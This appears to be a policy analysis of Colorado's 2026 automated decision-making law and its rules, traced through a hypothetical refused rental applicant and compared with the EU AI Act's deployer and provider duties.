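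### One refused tenant under the new law

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mostly concerns what a company must do for people it turns down. Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat in Denver. The property company uses software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay the rent. She scores 41, and the company refuses her on 10 February 2027. The software counted an eviction against her, but her former landlord had withdrawn the case.

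Before any of this, the software's provider must have given the property company documents that describe the software's intended and harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations, and that explain how to monitor it and review its results. The provider must also supply the information the company needs to explain refusals. It can withhold trade secrets if it tells the company it has done so.

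A provider that has never tested its software for racial bias may not know of any such limitation, and so have nothing to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public whether providers should have to describe their tests and results, or admit that they did no testing.

The property company must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form. After refusing the woman, it has 30 days, until 12 March, to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain her rights and how she can find out the software's name, version and provider, and the types and sources of data the software used.

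The Act does not expressly require the company to give reasons for the refusal. The attorney general's office added that requirement in its August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Under the draft, the company must state the principal reasons specifically, and citing its "internal standards or policies" does not count. If a score was one of the reasons, the company must disclose the score and the data behind it.

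The woman would therefore learn that she scored 41 out of 100, mainly because of an eviction, so she would know which record to dispute. As with American credit notices, the company would not have to tell her what score she needed.

She can then ask for her data and have factual errors corrected. If the company got the eviction record from someone else and has no documents to support it, her word is enough under the draft. The Act gives her no right to correct the score itself, but the draft requires the company to repeat the decision with the corrected data and tell her the result. This is a limited version of the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for refused borrowers.

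She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the refusal, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. The draft adds that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone other than the original decision-maker, and that AI may not assist with the review. It presumes that a review is commercially reasonable when a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, and it treats housing as such a need in its examples.

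This process could take too long for her to get the flat. If the company uses the full 30 days to explain the refusal, then 45 days to send her data and another 45 to complete the review, she will have her answer on 10 June. Under the draft, companies are to suspend a refusal during a correction or review "where possible". A landlord would have to keep the flat empty or let it only for a short time, and many will presumably say that this is not possible.

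The company must keep records for three years to show that it followed the law. These may include the software's version number and a log of changes. For each human review, the draft also requires the reviewer's name and training, the evidence available and a written justification. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found such records missing when Uber defended its dismissals.

If the company ignores her, she cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his office $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the office will probably rely heavily on complaints, as New York City does with its hiring law.

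### When a score counts as an influence

The woman has these rights only if the software "materially influenced" the decision. Under the Act, this means that the software was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome. If the leasing agent saw her score but also phoned her last landlord, who said she had often paid late, it is unclear how much the score mattered.

In August the attorney general's office asked for comments on two possible tests. Both presume that a score influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it. The property company would then have to produce evidence to the contrary:

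| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the score is too minor to count | Its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It was not a substantial factor, for example because other information mattered much more |
| Evidence that could help the company | The agent recorded a decision before seeing the score, never looked at it, decided against it or applied a fixed rule | The agent independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the refusal, and had the knowledge and authority to decide |

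Under Standard 1, the phone call would probably not excuse the company from explaining its decision, because a score still counts when other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2 it might, and she might then never learn about the false eviction, even if seeing it had made the agent more inclined to believe the former landlord. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned that the choice between the two standards would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

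In a revised draft of 6 October, the office chose Standard 2 and also accepted fixed cut-offs as evidence. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that an agent who reaches the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons has not been influenced by it, so the presumption "conflates correlation with causation".

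The Chamber is right that agreement with the scores doesn't prove that they influenced the decisions. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and only the property company has any. The company could also measure the scores' influence by having agents record provisional decisions on, for example, 100 applications before seeing the scores. If the agents changed 15 of those decisions after seeing them, the scores would clearly matter.

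California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover far fewer decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when software makes a decision without real human involvement. They would not apply if, for example, a leasing agent understands the score, analyses the other information and can overrule the software. California's rules also exempt many smaller companies, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

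### The dispute over naming sources

Businesses also objected to how much they would have to disclose about data. The October draft requires a company to name each source, including individual data brokers, courts and former employers. If other parties hold the relevant data, the company has 15 days to give the person a list of them. Crenshaw argues that companies cannot trace data through so many suppliers, and that the Act would not mention categories of data if it required companies to name every source.

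That reading seems weak, because the Act lists "sources" separately from "categories". Names also matter to the refused tenant, because if she can correct the false eviction record only in this company's files, the next landlord may buy the same record from the same broker. The complaint about time is more convincing, since a small landlord may need weeks to find out where its provider's supplier got a court record.

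Crenshaw also wants companies to be able to keep scores secret, since people could use them to work out how a model operates. A tenant learns very little about a model from one score, but a company that sends out thousands has more reason to worry. Without her score, the woman could not tell whether correcting the eviction had made any difference.

### Final rules, xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure

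The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The final text keeps the presumption for scores, rankings and recommendations that the deployer reviews before or during the decision. Staney advises employers to keep evidence of what else a recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the software.

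The rules give companies about six weeks to prepare, though Crenshaw had asked for a year. The attorney general's office offered only a nonbinding promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

xAI's case was still open in October, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that the case could delay the new law. However, xAI brought it against the 2024 Act, and the duty to prevent discrimination is gone. To stop the new law, xAI would probably have to attack the disclosures instead, perhaps with free speech arguments like those it has used against California's law on training data.

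The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists the order among the complications facing companies in Colorado. But an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for 1 January.

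### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act resembles Colorado's abandoned law more than the state's new one, because it puts duties on the provider and the deployer before anyone has been refused anything.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. An EU provider is less able than one in Colorado to remain ignorant of these matters, because other articles require it to test the system and examine the training data for bias.

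Under Article 26, a deployer must follow those instructions and have competent, trained people with enough authority oversee the system. It must monitor how the system works, and if it suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

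Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

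The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention tenant screening. But software that estimates whether someone can pay their rent probably assesses creditworthiness, so a European landlord using it might have to do an assessment under Article 27.

| Subject | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado's new law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Every year | None | Before first use, by some deployers |
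| Human involvement | Appeal after a refusal, if technically feasible | Review after a refusal, if commercially reasonable | Oversight while the system is in use |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Evidence of compliance, for three years | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| Start | Repealed | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |

These EU duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amendment passed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the amendment delayed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

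The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. It said that official guidance and the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It argued that without these, compliance would cost companies much more than it should.

This is a good reason to give providers more time, since they have to design and test their systems against the standards. It is a weaker reason to delay some of the deployers' duties, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI or to keep logs it already has. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market at the starting date until their design changes significantly.

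### Duties at the decision or on the whole system

Polis and the businesses that opposed the 2024 Act preferred duties that arise when a company makes a decision about someone. One argument for such duties is that they direct a company's effort to people it has refused rather than to yearly assessments that few people may read. A refused person can also supply facts the company lacks, such as the withdrawal of the eviction case.

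Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that such duties work only if people can identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Colorado's requirement to give specific reasons partly meets this condition, but the tenant still has to read, understand and act on the notice while she looks for somewhere else to live.

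The case for duties on the whole system rests largely on Edwards and Veale's point about harm to groups. If the software rejected 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants with equally good payment records, an impact assessment might reveal the disparity, and the 2024 Act would have required the company to address it.

Privacy and consumer groups think even the remaining duties are too easy to avoid. EPIC, a privacy organisation, said at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

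The 2024 Act also had a serious weakness, because companies would have assessed themselves without having to publish the results. New York's experience with audits paid for by employers gives little reason to expect frank assessments. Even so, Colorado seems to have given up too much, because duties that apply when a company makes a decision about someone are a poor way to find discrimination, though they are better for finding a mistake in one person's file.

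Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, but the new law requires courts to divide fault between the provider and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own part in discrimination. This would make it harder for a provider to blame a customer for everything, as Workday does, when the customer used the software as intended. But the new law does not expressly require deployers to record applicants' race, age or disability, or to compare results between groups. A tenant who suspects discrimination could therefore lack the same data as the applicants in *Mobley*.

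### What a deployer cannot inspect

Some of these duties require only good records, but others assume that a deployer can find out how its software works:

| Duty | What the deployer needs | Can it manage alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that it uses AI | Knowledge of its own software | Yes |
| Correcting data and deciding again | The data used, and a way to resubmit it | Usually |
| Monitoring under Article 26 | The provider's instructions and its own results | Mostly |
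| Assessing the risk of discrimination | Results for each group, and information about training data | Only in part |
| Giving the true principal reasons | How the score depended on this person's data | Only if the model is simple |
| Checking whether the software malfunctioned | The provider's tests and logs, and perhaps the model | Rarely |

Colorado's August draft is strictest about reasons. Under the draft, a deployer breaks the law if it "is not able to explain" how the software influenced a decision or used a person's data. The CFPB took a similar position on lenders before it withdrew its circular. Unless the model is simple, the property company would need the provider's help to be sure of the principal reasons for a decision.

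The provider may refuse to help, citing trade secrecy. The draft tells the provider to find a way to supply enough information without revealing the secret, but does not explain how. Providers will probably send a list of reasons with each score, and a landlord with only black-box access will have trouble checking that these are the real reasons for the score.

The draft also expects a human reviewer to investigate the software in some cases. In one example, a company refuses to renew a tenant's lease although the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time. The reviewer suspects a malfunction, and the company would find it very hard to justify not auditing the system. A small landlord cannot audit somebody else's model. But if the company cannot correct the software, the draft requires the reviewer to set its output aside and decide afresh from the tenant's own evidence.
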